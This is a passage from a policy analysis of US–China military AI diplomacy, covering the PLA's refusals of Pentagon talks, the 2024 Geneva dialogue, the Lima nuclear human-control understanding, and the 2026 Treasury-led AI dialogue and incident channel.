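The requests were not classified, and Allen says hardly anything the United States tells China through formal channels is classified. But the US government had not publicly acknowledged the requests, and he wanted other countries to know which side was refusing to talk.

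Allen was a senior official in the office concerned, so he was in a good position to know what happened. But he does not say which channel the Pentagon used, who made the request, or what reason the PLA gave, all of which would help someone choose a venue. A Chinese delegation might refuse to discuss AI because its superiors have forbidden the subject, or because none of its members know the subject and finding someone who does would mean asking another part of the PLA for a favour. The Joint AI Center had no obvious Chinese equivalent, which may have contributed to the refusal, though Allen does not suggest that it did.

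Meanwhile, prominent Chinese figures were publicly calling for talks. Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, wrote in the New York Times in 2020 that the two countries would almost certainly need more rules, including on AI. Fu Ying, a vice chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, published similar appeals. Allen sees a gap between China's words and its actions. That is a fair description of the country as a whole, but neither Zhou nor Fu could put an item on the PLA's agenda. They may have been sincere but failed to persuade the people who decide.

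### Ratner's account

In December 2024, a more senior official, Ely Ratner, described a broader refusal. Ratner, then the assistant secretary of defense for Indo-Pacific security affairs, was presenting the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power at CSIS. Asked about China's nuclear arsenal, he said that American officials at several levels had tried to discuss the PLA's modernisation, and that the answer so far had been "no, we are not going to talk about that" (Department of Defense, *ASD Ratner and DASD Chase Discussion on the CMPR at CSIS*, 2024).

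He called this an "explicit refusal" and said something similar was true of space and cyber, where the two sides were not having the strategic conversations they needed about reducing risk. His wording doesn't make clear whether the PLA had refused outright to discuss those subjects or the talks had just been limited.

Ratner did not mention AI in that answer, so it is not evidence of a third refused request. But AI is a large part of what the Pentagon means by Chinese military modernisation. The report he was presenting described the PLA's vision of "intelligentized warfare", which involves more use of AI and other advanced technologies at every level of war, according to Defense One's *US military needs to talk to China on space, cyber issues*. If the PLA will not discuss its modernisation, it is unlikely to discuss the software in its new weapons.

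Michael Chase, who ran the Pentagon's China desk and appeared alongside Ratner, listed mid-level discussions held that year on operational safety, terminology and crisis communications. He thought even modest talks about cyberspace were useful, because one side could explain in advance how it would respond to a particular activity and perhaps deter it. The same could be true of AI. For example, an American officer could explain how the Navy would respond to an uncrewed boat that came too close, without asking how the boat's software worked.

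Allen and Ratner are both American and had reason to present the Pentagon as the side that wanted to talk. Their accounts are consistent with each other and fit the PLA's general secrecy, but a Chinese officer who attended the same meetings might describe the requests as one-sided or badly timed. The nearest thing to a Chinese explanation comes from scholars, a ministry spokesman, and a 2015 article by Zhou Bo about American law.

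### Why the PLA might refuse

Allen's own explanation is that China had little to gain. The United States was already publishing a good deal about how it tried to make military AI safe, so the PLA could read about American policy without offering anything in return. China was also getting credit for its public statements. Allen cites a 2021 headline in the Global Times, a Party newspaper, that presented China's call to regulate military AI as a sign of global responsibility. Allen also cites a book by an Oxford AI researcher that treated Chinese diplomacy on the subject as encouraging.

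This explains why refusing did China little harm, but a country can have a good reputation and also hold talks, so the PLA must also have seen some disadvantage in talking. Allen hoped that publicity would at least make it clear who was refusing. But if embarrassment were enough to change the PLA's mind, Ratner would probably have reported more progress two and a half years later.

The most likely drawback of talking is the loss of secrecy. A military that thinks it is behind may reveal a weakness just by answering a question about its tests. Chase told the CSIS audience that PLA media use a slogan, the "five incapables", for commanders who struggle with tasks such as judging a situation or handling the unexpected. The PLA has good reason to prepare its commanders for unexpected events such as an AI system failing at sea, but it would probably rather not discuss their shortcomings with the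 Americans.

A confident military can also want secrecy. Some Chinese scholars told Haenle that the PLA was putting deterrence ahead of dialogue, and that contacts that reduce uncertainty could work against its aims. On this view, an American admiral who does not know how a Chinese drone will behave may keep his ships further away. But he may instead assume the drone is a threat and shoot it down.

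Secrecy could also explain which topics the PLA has been willing to discuss. It reviews encounters at sea, where each side can already watch the other's ships. But according to Ratner, it refused to discuss modernisation, a subject on which the Americans would have learned something they could not see for themselves.

Another explanation is that Beijing uses military contact as leverage. China cut military communications in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The Pentagon complained that China had since "refused, cancelled, or ignored" a series of senior-level dialogues. Contact resumed after Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2023) described a familiar pattern in which China stops the talks, then offers to resume them as a "concession" in exchange for something else.

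In November 2024, Dong declined to meet Austin at a summit of defence officials in Laos. China cited American arms sales to Taiwan, Robertson (2024) reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*. In late October, Washington had announced sales of radars worth up to $828 million and air defence systems worth up to $1.16 billion. A senior American defence official doubted that this was the real reason, recalling that China had earlier cited sanctions and the incident with its spy balloon over the United States. The official did not know whether the refusal would lead to a wider pause like the one in 2022.

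Within days of that refusal, Xi and Biden met in Peru and made their promise on human control of nuclear weapons. China was therefore willing to make a promise about military AI even though its defence minister was, for a while, refusing to see his American counterpart over Taiwan.

Leverage therefore explains when the PLA stops talking much better than it explains what the PLA will talk about. In the year Ratner was describing, the channels had mostly been open and the PLA still would not discuss its modernisation, so Taiwan cannot be the whole reason. This is discouraging for the Pentagon, because better relations may bring back the meetings without putting AI on the agenda.

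### The Chinese reply

Chinese officials complain that Washington asks for hotlines while sending more forces to the region. After reports in 2021 that Austin had tried to reach General Xu Qiliang, Tan Kefei, the Chinese defence ministry spokesman, said that the United States should not claim to want a hotline while it "keeps boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific". Haenle says that some Chinese scholars see talks about operations as an unwelcome endorsement of what American forces do near China.

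The objection has some merit, even if it also serves as an excuse. Suppose the two navies agree that uncrewed boats must stay a certain distance from crewed ships. The rule would make the South China Sea safer, including for the US Navy, whose presence there Beijing opposes. The PLA might reasonably think it was making a concession that mostly benefits the Americans.

The United States answers that its ships are already there and an accident would hurt both sides. That is a good reason to agree on safety rules, and the PLA has accepted it in the maritime talks while still objecting to the American presence. It is a weaker reason for China to tell the Americans how its AI works.

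Chinese opinion also varies. Yang Yi, a former head of the strategic studies institute at China's National Defense University, has argued for resuming high-level exchanges to build trust. Another Chinese scholar called the existing measures between the two countries "rudimentary" compared with those of the Cold War.

### What American law would allow

The Pentagon could not discuss everything with the PLA even if the PLA agreed, because Section 1201 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000* (1999) limits American military contacts with it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, explains in *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China* that Chinese officers had gained broad access to American warships, exercises and manuals under the Clinton administration. Congress imposed the limits once it became clear that China had obtained nuclear weapons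 technology by spying.

The law forbids the defense secretary to authorise exchanges that "create a national security risk" by exposing the PLA to certain areas of American military activity. *FY 2000 Defense Authorization Act Now Handicaps the US Military* (Zhou, 2015) counts 12 of these areas, which include force projection, nuclear operations, advanced joint combat, advanced logistics, surveillance and reconnaissance, joint warfighting experiments and military space operations. The law exempts search-and-rescue and humanitarian work, and it requires the Pentagon to report to Congress each year on its contacts with the PLA.

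The law dates from 1999 and Zhou's examples don't include AI, but AI now has uses in nearly all of them. Whether the Americans can lawfully discuss AI therefore depends on what the AI does and how much they reveal.

An American official could safely explain Directive 3000.09, which is public. A promise that American uncrewed boats will stop when they lose contact should also be possible, since it would resemble the two militaries' existing rules for ships. Demonstrating Maven to a Chinese delegation would be harder to justify, because commanders use it to combine intelligence, which is close to surveillance and reconnaissance. Results from trials of autonomous weapons could fall under joint warfighting experiments, and details of an early-warning system under nuclear operations. Even software for planning supply convoys might count as advanced logistics.

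These are interpretations of broad categories, and in practice the secretary decides what counts as a risk. Zhou calls this a waiver and one of the law's two "backdoors". The Pentagon asked twice for a conversation about AI, so it evidently thought that some conversation on the subject was lawful.

The law makes it harder for the Pentagon to prove its claims to the PLA than to talk to it. After an accident, the Pentagon could say that it had tested the weapon thoroughly, but the secretary would find it hard to release the records that would prove it. The PLA could then ask why it should open its own records when US law restricts what the Pentagon can show in return.

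Zhou complained in 2015 that Washington applied the law selectively. When the Americans wanted to learn about Chinese nuclear, space or cyber capabilities, he wrote, they stressed that the secretary could allow the exchange, but they cited the restrictions when the PLA was curious about something they preferred to hide. He found this discriminatory, but he also noticed that PLA officers could easily use the law to embarrass the Americans, by pointing out that talks on nuclear, space and cyber issues were "inappropriate" under it.

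Ratner raised the same three subjects, nuclear weapons, space and cyber, nine years later. Zhou was writing before the AI requests, and he does not say how often the PLA used this argument. But he shows that a Chinese delegation had a ready way to refuse an American request without admitting that it wanted to keep its own secrets.

The restriction covers military exchanges with representatives of the PLA, so a meeting with a Chinese diplomat would seem to fall outside it. But under the Pentagon's ordinary secrecy rules, an American official would still have no more freedom to give classified test results to a diplomat than to a general.

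### Better relations in 2026

In December 2025 the Pentagon promised a wider range of communications with the PLA, focused on strategic stability and avoiding clashes. The promise appears in the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), the next edition of the report that Ratner had presented. Alvaro Smith said much the same to Ye Jiang at that month's policy talks, according to the Department of War. The Pentagon's account of the meeting does not mention AI, though it could come up under strategic stability.

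Hegseth then went to Beijing with Trump in May 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that no American defence secretary had joined a president's state visit there for decades. Chinese experts told the newspaper that they expected Dong to join the talks and that the summit might cover nuclear weapons and military communications.

*Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinese analysts thought the two presidents might discuss channels for communicating about military AI risks. The war with Iran had made the subject more urgent, because the American military had used AI more extensively there than in any earlier war. The analysts looked to the presidents, not the defence ministers, to open such a channel.

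On 23 July Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, met Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, at the Pentagon. Robson's report in Stars and Stripes presented the meeting as one of several signs of a renewed effort to improve communication between the two militaries. But Ma is a diplomat, so the Pentagon was talking to China's foreign ministry rather than its military.

Colby and Ma may have been close in rank, but they would have been poorly matched for a discussion of military AI. Colby could have explained the American directive on autonomous weapons, but Ma could not speak for the PLA. Ma could still have carried a message home and helped prepare the next summit, which may have been the purpose of the meeting. Colby said only that his side dealt with the Chinese with "respect, candor, and realism".

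A few days later Smith spoke at the Chinese embassy's celebration of the PLA's 99th anniversary. He said that communication between the two militaries was "stronger than it has been in years" and that the Pentagon was repairing a channel that had once been broken. The meetings that followed suggest that he was right, although guests at such events tend to speak kindly of their hosts. The ambassador, Xie Feng, welcomed the improvement and listed Taiwan first among four "red lines" that Washington should not challenge. The dispute over Taiwan, which stopped the talks in 2022 and 2024, could therefore stop them again.

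The most concrete step came at the Washington summit in September, when the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). They also agreed to keep searching for the remains of American soldiers in China, one of the few subjects on which Chase had found the PLA cooperative. The presidents put AI incidents in a separate channel.

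Neither government appears to have announced a signature by early December. In *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, the Russian journalist Церковный (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report in mid-November that disagreements inside the Trump administration were slowing the negotiations. The two sides hoped to reach an agreement before a summit in Shenzhen. This is second-hand news from unnamed sources, so it deserves some caution. If it is correct, the delay came from Washington, and the usual American complaint about Chinese reluctance does not apply.

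The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, with Xanthi Carras representing the United States and Senior Colonel Wang Wei representing China. The pairing was sensible because both work on relations between the two militaries and neither is senior enough to cause a dispute over protocol. The Pentagon said they discussed additional channels for managing crises and quicker ways to communicate (Newsroom America, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026). The Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, Chen Xi, said they discussed carrying out what the presidents had agreed and avoiding miscalculation (Xinhua, *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S*, 2026).

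Neither side mentioned AI in its account of the meeting. Both accounts are only a few sentences long, so the subject may have come up, and "additional channels" could refer to it. But the meeting was about crisis communications, and it took place less than six weeks after the presidents had agreed on a channel for AI incidents. If the working group had been given any part in that channel, one side would probably have said so.

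The Shanghai maritime talks followed two weeks later. The PLA Navy's announcement, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), covered the security situation at sea and in the air, the rules for encounters, and the topics for the 2027 working group. It did not mention AI or uncrewed vessels.

There may soon be a chance to raise AI at a higher level. Chen confirmed the working group meeting on 13 November when asked about reports that the US defence secretary and the American commander in the Pacific might visit China. He replied that the two defence establishments were coordinating on dialogues at different levels, but he confirmed neither trip (Global Times, 2026).

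## What have diplomats achieved on military AI without the armed forces?

China's diplomats were willing to discuss AI while the PLA was refusing to. In May 2024 they met American officials in Geneva for the two governments' first official talks on the subject. Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons after about a year of negotiation. Chinese diplomats have also presented positions on autonomous weapons at the United Nations for years.

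### The Geneva meeting

The meeting resulted from the November 2023 summit at Woodside, near San Francisco, where Biden and Xi agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026) that he and his Chinese counterpart had prepared the proposal for the two presidents. His counterpart was Wang Yi, who is both foreign minister and head of the Party's foreign affairs office. According to NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence* (2024), Sullivan and Wang decided in Bangkok in January 2024 to hold the first round that spring.

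American officials played down the meeting in advance, telling reporters that they wanted to exchange views on technical risks and were not looking for "deliverables". One of them compared the talks to Cold War efforts with the Soviet Union to prevent a nuclear war, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024).

The table shows who attended and what each side said it raised. The American column comes from the White House, and the Chinese column comes from a Foreign Ministry statement translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

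| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leads | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the MFA's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs |
| Others taking part | Department of Commerce | Ministry of Science and Technology; National Development and Reform Commission; Cyberspace Administration; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; the Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
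| Defence ministry or armed forces | None listed | None listed |
| Main complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American "restrictions and pressure" on Chinese AI |
| Main request | Open lines of communication on AI risk | A leading role for the United Nations in governing AI |

The official who spoke to Radio Free Asia said that the American delegation planned to express concern about the PLA's growing focus on AI. The White House afterwards mentioned only "misuse" and did not explain the word, so it is unclear whether the delegation followed the plan. If it did, it was complaining to Yang, a diplomat who handles relations with North America and who could report the complaint to his minister but could not answer it.

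The Chinese had come mainly to talk about chips. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that they tried to reverse the tightening American limits on technology transfers and suggested joint research projects. They also had a new grievance, because Reuters had reported earlier that month that Washington was considering restricting the most advanced AI models as well. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), Li Haidong, a professor at the China Foreign Affairs University, accused the United States of tending to "weaponize" AI to hold China back.

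The two governments published their complaints separately the next day (Keaten and Chan, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse of AI' by China*). They issued no joint statement and reached no agreement. Neither side had planned for an agreement, so this was not a failed negotiation, but it left no document that later officials could build on.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put its North American department in charge of the meeting, although its Department of Arms Control handles international negotiations on AI. Geopolitechs' *A few thoughts* infers from this that Beijing saw the meeting chiefly as part of US–China relations, much like climate talks, with AI safety in second place. It calls the meeting "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but also a success of a kind, given how tense relations were. Arms control diplomats could not have spoken for the PLA either, but the Americans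 could at least have asked them what China meant by an autonomous weapon.

The American side was not an obvious match for a military discussion either. Its leads worked on technology and national security. The third department, Commerce, housed both the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, and the group that ran the export controls China was protesting. The White House did not say which group sent people.

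Analysts disagree about who attended the Geneva talks. Asia Society writes that technical expertise was "sorely lacking". Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The published lists cannot settle the question because they name the leads and the organisations but not the other delegates. Both accounts could be partly right if specialists attended but policy officials did most of the talking. Singer's description of the Chinese side also needs some qualification, since China's science and industry ministries both sent people.

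### Why no second round followed

Both governments at first expected to meet again. After Sullivan visited Beijing in late August 2024, China announced that the two sides had agreed to arrange a second round of AI talks (translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*). The Americans were more cautious. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentions "next steps" on AI safety but no second round, and Sullivan spoke only of "work towards another round" in the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024).

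The same sentence of the Chinese announcement promised a video call between theatre commanders. Admiral Paparo and General Wu held that call in September. The AI talks never resumed, although Biden was in office for almost five more months.

Neither government has explained why the channel did not survive the change of administration. Asia Society argues that the main reason was that its staff were generalists from the diplomatic service and the NSC, not people from institutions with technical capacity and authority over frontier models. A simpler explanation is that Biden's party lost the election and the new administration had no interest in continuing his talks.

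The record of the defence track counts against Asia Society's version. The Defense Policy Coordination Talks also pair generalists who lack expertise in AI and command no forces, yet they survived the transition. The Pentagon's China desk has a new head but still meets the same Chinese office. A channel can therefore outlive an election without technical experts or powerful officials, provided each side has a permanent office that holds the meeting as part of its ordinary work. The Geneva talks had no such office on the American side. Center's post as special envoy disappeared, and he was a former diplomat by the time *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (Summers, Acovino and Jarenwattananon, 2026) reported his doubts about the next attempt.

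The Trump administration's later behaviour supports the same conclusion. In May 2026 it agreed to a new AI dialogue with China, although Asia Society was still writing in July that both governments lacked institutions with the right mix of expertise and authority. If that lack had been the main obstacle, it should have prevented the new dialogue too. The main change was in the two leaders' interest in holding one.

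But the change of administration cannot explain why no second round took place in the eight months between the Geneva meeting and Trump's inauguration. The approaching election may have made it awkward to fix a date. China may also have been in no hurry, because the Americans had made no concessions on chips. Singer says Washington rejected a "chips for safety" bargain in 2024, under which it would have eased export controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. Organising a second round also meant getting nine organisations to agree on an agenda, while the theatre commanders needed only a time and a video link.

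The election therefore better explains why the talks stopped. Asia Society's argument is more useful for explaining why they were so easy to drop. Nobody in Geneva had set up a working group, a shared list of definitions or a date for the next meeting, all of which officials with a joint technical job might have wanted.

### The Lima understanding

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

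China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts of the meeting. The main one, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same words about nuclear weapons but leaves out military AI in general and the American line about addressing the risks of AI systems. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which the ministry's spokesperson put out less than four hours later, includes both. China had therefore accepted the whole text, but someone who read only the main Chinese account would have missed the part that applied to drones, targeting and everything else short of a nuclear launch. The ministry may just have been trying to save space.

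The idea predates the Geneva talks. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported that Sullivan had suggested in 2023 that the nuclear powers could require "a human in the loop" for the command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons. The Lima wording is narrower, because it covers the decision to use the weapons but not the systems that warn leaders of an incoming attack or carry out the order.

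Sullivan has given slightly different accounts of how long the negotiation took. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) puts it at "more than a year", while in his PBS interview he said it took nearly a year. Woodside and Lima were a year and a day apart. When asked in Lima whether China's position had moved, he said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and that there was one now (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

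This modest sentence took a long time to agree, though few people would argue for letting a computer start a nuclear war and Sullivan himself said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing over control. He gives two reasons for the delay. The Chinese are wary of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would be seen to disagree with Moscow if it agreed. Neither reason concerns software, so the talks would have benefited from a senior official who could weigh the relationship with Russia, not from more engineers.

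It is not publicly known who drafted the sentence. Sullivan and Wang Yi were the main channel between the two leaders, and AI was on their agenda when they met in August 2024. On the same trip, Sullivan met General Zhang Youxia. He later listed Taiwan, the South China Sea and cyber issues as examples of what such a meeting could cover, but did not mention nuclear weapons or AI. Xi may well have consulted the PLA before making a promise about its nuclear weapons, but neither government has said so. The only Chinese officials the MFA listed as attending in Lima were Wang and Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff.

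### Diplomats or presidents?

The understanding that a human would decide whether to use nuclear weapons had to come from the two leaders because it was a promise about their own behaviour. The American president has sole authority to order the use of US nuclear weapons, and Xi chairs the commission that commands China's, so a diplomat would have been making the promise on their behalf.

Xi's agreement also committed the PLA, which a foreign minister's signature could not have done. The US armed forces had effectively agreed already. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon had promised to keep a human involved in every step critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use, which is more than Biden promised in Lima. American negotiators were therefore asking China to accept part of an existing American policy.

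The diplomats' part in settling the question seems to have gone beyond writing down what the presidents decided. The presidents had met at Woodside a year earlier without agreeing on the sentence, so a summit was not enough. Civilian officials had to find words that Beijing could accept despite its suspicion of Washington and its ties to Moscow. It helped that Sullivan worked directly for the president. A State Department official of Center's rank probably could not have done the same. When a reporter asked before Geneva about a nuclear pledge, the American official declined even to discuss its chances.

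The subject was also unusually easy to settle without the armed forces, because neither side has to reveal how a system works, share a test result or change an order to a ship to keep the promise. A rule for uncrewed boats that lose their radio link would have been harder to agree on, because Xi would first have had to ask the navy whether its boats could comply.

In the second Lima sentence, diplomats went further without such information and promised that their governments would be prudent and responsible. Nobody can say whether a particular drone breaks that promise, because neither government has said what would make a drone imprudent.

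An agreement between presidents also depends on whether their successors carry it out. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would do so, he answered, "No, obviously not". In July 2026, Asia Society still called the agreement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Trump and Xi have since reached a broader one on human involvement in military decisions. Like the earlier agreement, it was made between leaders, and its details have not been published.

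### China's words at the United Nations

Multilateral talks provide the fullest public record of what Chinese diplomats are willing to say about military AI. In 2018, at the UN discussions on autonomous weapons held in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons, China said it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not propose banning their development.

In papers from 2018 and 2022, China defined the weapons it had in mind by five features: they are lethal, they run without any human control for the whole of a task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn and expand their abilities beyond what humans expect. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. A drone that picks its own targets but can be switched off would appear to fall outside the definition. The 2022 paper called weapons that fit the definition "unacceptable"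 and put the rest in an "acceptable" category, for which it asked only for compliance with the laws of war.

A separate Chinese paper, from 2021, dealt with military AI more broadly. It urged countries, especially the major ones, to develop the technology prudently and responsibly and not to seek absolute military advantage. The MFA may be unable to describe a PLA test range, but its call for prudent and responsible development was very close to the wording that both presidents accepted in Lima three years later.

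The two governments have found it easier to endorse the same documents on civilian AI than on military AI. Both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, and in 2024 each co-sponsored the other's AI resolution at the UN General Assembly. The American resolution expressly covered only non-military uses.

US and Chinese diplomats have diverged on texts about military AI. In 2023 the United States drew up the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding principles. More than 50 other governments had joined by June 2024, but China had declined, China-US Focus reported. Chinese experts generally prefer to negotiate such rules at the UN, where developing countries have a voice, according to Geopolitechs, whose author used to practise international law. The author also criticised the UN's record, saying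 it had produced no treaty on cybersecurity or data in decades.

Governments have also held a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. Both countries endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed the final document and China did not. Neither country signed at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. By then the American position had changed more than the Chinese one, so China's absence from the signatories can no longer be treated as the main obstacle to such texts.

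The Seoul document called for human control over nuclear weapons, covering the steps that inform and carry out a decision as well as the decision itself. China turned it down two months before accepting the narrower sentence in Lima. When a reporter asked Sullivan what had changed, he said the Chinese would have to answer that. The narrower wording could be part of the explanation. The setting could be too, since Beijing might rather make a promise to the United States as an equal than join a text that American allies had drafted. Either way, a refusal by Chinese diplomats at a summit is a poor guide to what Xi will accept from another president.

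### Allen's charge about exports

In 2019, before he joined the Joint AI Center, Gregory Allen accused China of selling the sort of weapon its diplomats warn about. He wrote that Chinese companies were already exporting armed drones with autonomous features, such as the Blowfish A2, a small helicopter drone that its maker, Ziyan, advertised as able to carry out precision strikes autonomously. China was then expressing concern at the UN about an arms race in AI.

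The charge is serious, but an advertisement is weak evidence of what a drone can do. Companies that sell weapons have reason to exaggerate, and "autonomous" may mean only that the drone flies itself to a place a person has chosen.

China generally answers criticism of its arms sales by saying that it exports arms only when this helps the buyer defend itself, without harming regional peace or interfering in the buyer's internal affairs. That answer does not address autonomy. A better defence is that, under China's own definition, the drone is not one of the weapons it wants to ban if an operator can call it back, so the MFA has not contradicted itself. But this defence would make the diplomats' proposal look less generous, because the ban would not affect China's existing exports.

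An American diplomat could not learn from the Department of Arms Control how much human control the Blowfish really allows, because the people who know work for the manufacturer, its customers and perhaps the PLA.

### What the armed forces could use

If a Chinese warning system raised the kind of false alarm that Allen worries about, then under the Lima understanding a person, not a machine, should decide whether to fire back. That safeguard is worth having, but the understanding does not require anyone to check the sensors first, and it sets no minimum time for the decision. A frightened leader who had four minutes to decide and fired back because of a false report would still comply with it.

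To make the promise more useful, the two sides would have to discuss doctrine, such as whether commanders may act on a machine's warning before a second source confirms it. They would also have to compare how they test such systems and agree on whom to call when one fails. The diplomats have published nothing on these questions. China-US Focus suggested in June 2024 that later rounds might include defence officials. Those officials could have started on these questions, but there were no later rounds.

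The diplomats still compare fairly well with the defence track. By the end of 2024 the Pentagon had no publicly known agreement with the PLA on AI, while the diplomats, with the help of two presidents, had obtained a one-sentence commitment that binds both armed forces, at least for as long as their leaders choose to honour it.

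## Why did the 2026 AI dialogue go through the US Treasury, and what happened to the military questions?

When Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments should talk about AI, their trade negotiators already had a busy channel, and the governments used it for the AI talks. Military questions were largely absent until 20 November, when Bessent announced an understanding that Beijing does not appear to have confirmed.

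### How AI joined the trade talks

The dialogue came out of Trump's summit in Beijing. On 14 May, during the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI. According to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026), they also planned a protocol of best practices to stop non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Criminals and terrorists are a convenient subject for rivals, who can discuss them without revealing anything about their own armed forces.

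Five days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, confirmed that the two leaders had agreed on talks between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). He did not say which ministry would lead them. Sheehan writes that Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, reportedly helped set up the dialogue with Bessent before the summit, although the Chinese finance ministry has little to do with AI policy.

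In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the first session would take place before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent had said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) attributed Washington's interest in talks to worry about falling behind, since China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries.

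The session took place on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters. Bessent and He Lifeng led the two sides, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, also took part. According to Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), the most urgent issue was a trade truce due to expire on 10 November, and Washington also wanted more rare-earth magnets. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in its headline but otherwise only in its last sentence, which gives no details.

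China's commerce ministry soon made the arrangement official when its spokesman said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as part of the eighth round of those consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported that Bessent called the meeting "very successful". These accounts name only economic officials as participants.

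### Why the Treasury?

Neither government has fully explained why the dialogue went through the Treasury. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, published around the time of the Beijing summit, attributes the choice to the frequent and fairly stable channel that the trade teams had developed over many rounds of negotiation. The record supports this, since the trade consultations had reached their eighth round by September 2026, while the AI talks in Geneva were held only once.

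The trade teams also had better access to the leaders. He Lifeng belongs to the Politburo and runs the office of the Party's economic commission, which Xi chairs, as Sheehan notes. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side in Geneva, headed one department of the foreign ministry. Bessent travelled with Trump to the summits, and he said in a speech on 10 November that the relationship between the two presidents now defined US–China relations (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)). Anyone who believes that would want the AI talks run by an official who attends the presidents' meetings.

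The choice of venue also reflected what people expected to discuss. Fudan University's analysis predicted that the dialogue would lean towards trade matters, including export controls, and towards the governance of AI models. Economic officials are a sensible choice for that agenda, but a poor one for military questions such as what an uncrewed boat should do when it loses its radio link. There is no sign that anyone expected them to settle such questions.

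The diplomats and national security staff who had led the Geneva talks lost the most from the arrangement. After the Beijing summit, Sheehan still thought there was a strong possibility that the foreign ministry would lead the Chinese side again.

The Pentagon did not lose a role when the dialogue went through the Treasury, because it had no listed role in Geneva either. It could in principle have sent someone to New York as part of Bessent's delegation. Sheehan described the roles of the other American departments as very much undecided, and neither government appears to have published a full list of who attended in September.

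### Two agreements at one summit

The Washington summit ended on 25 September, and the White House published its results late that night. It announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text, published the next day, is almost the same but uses the term "AI" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

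According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". China did not use the name in its own announcement. The difference matters because the name also determines what the incident channel covers. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, which would include the software in a drone, but a Chinese official might reasonably take the phrase to mean only the most advanced models.

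The channel seems to have been Bessent's project. Berkowitz reports that Bessent focused on it during the weekend talks in New York. American officials then announced it before the two presidents met, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

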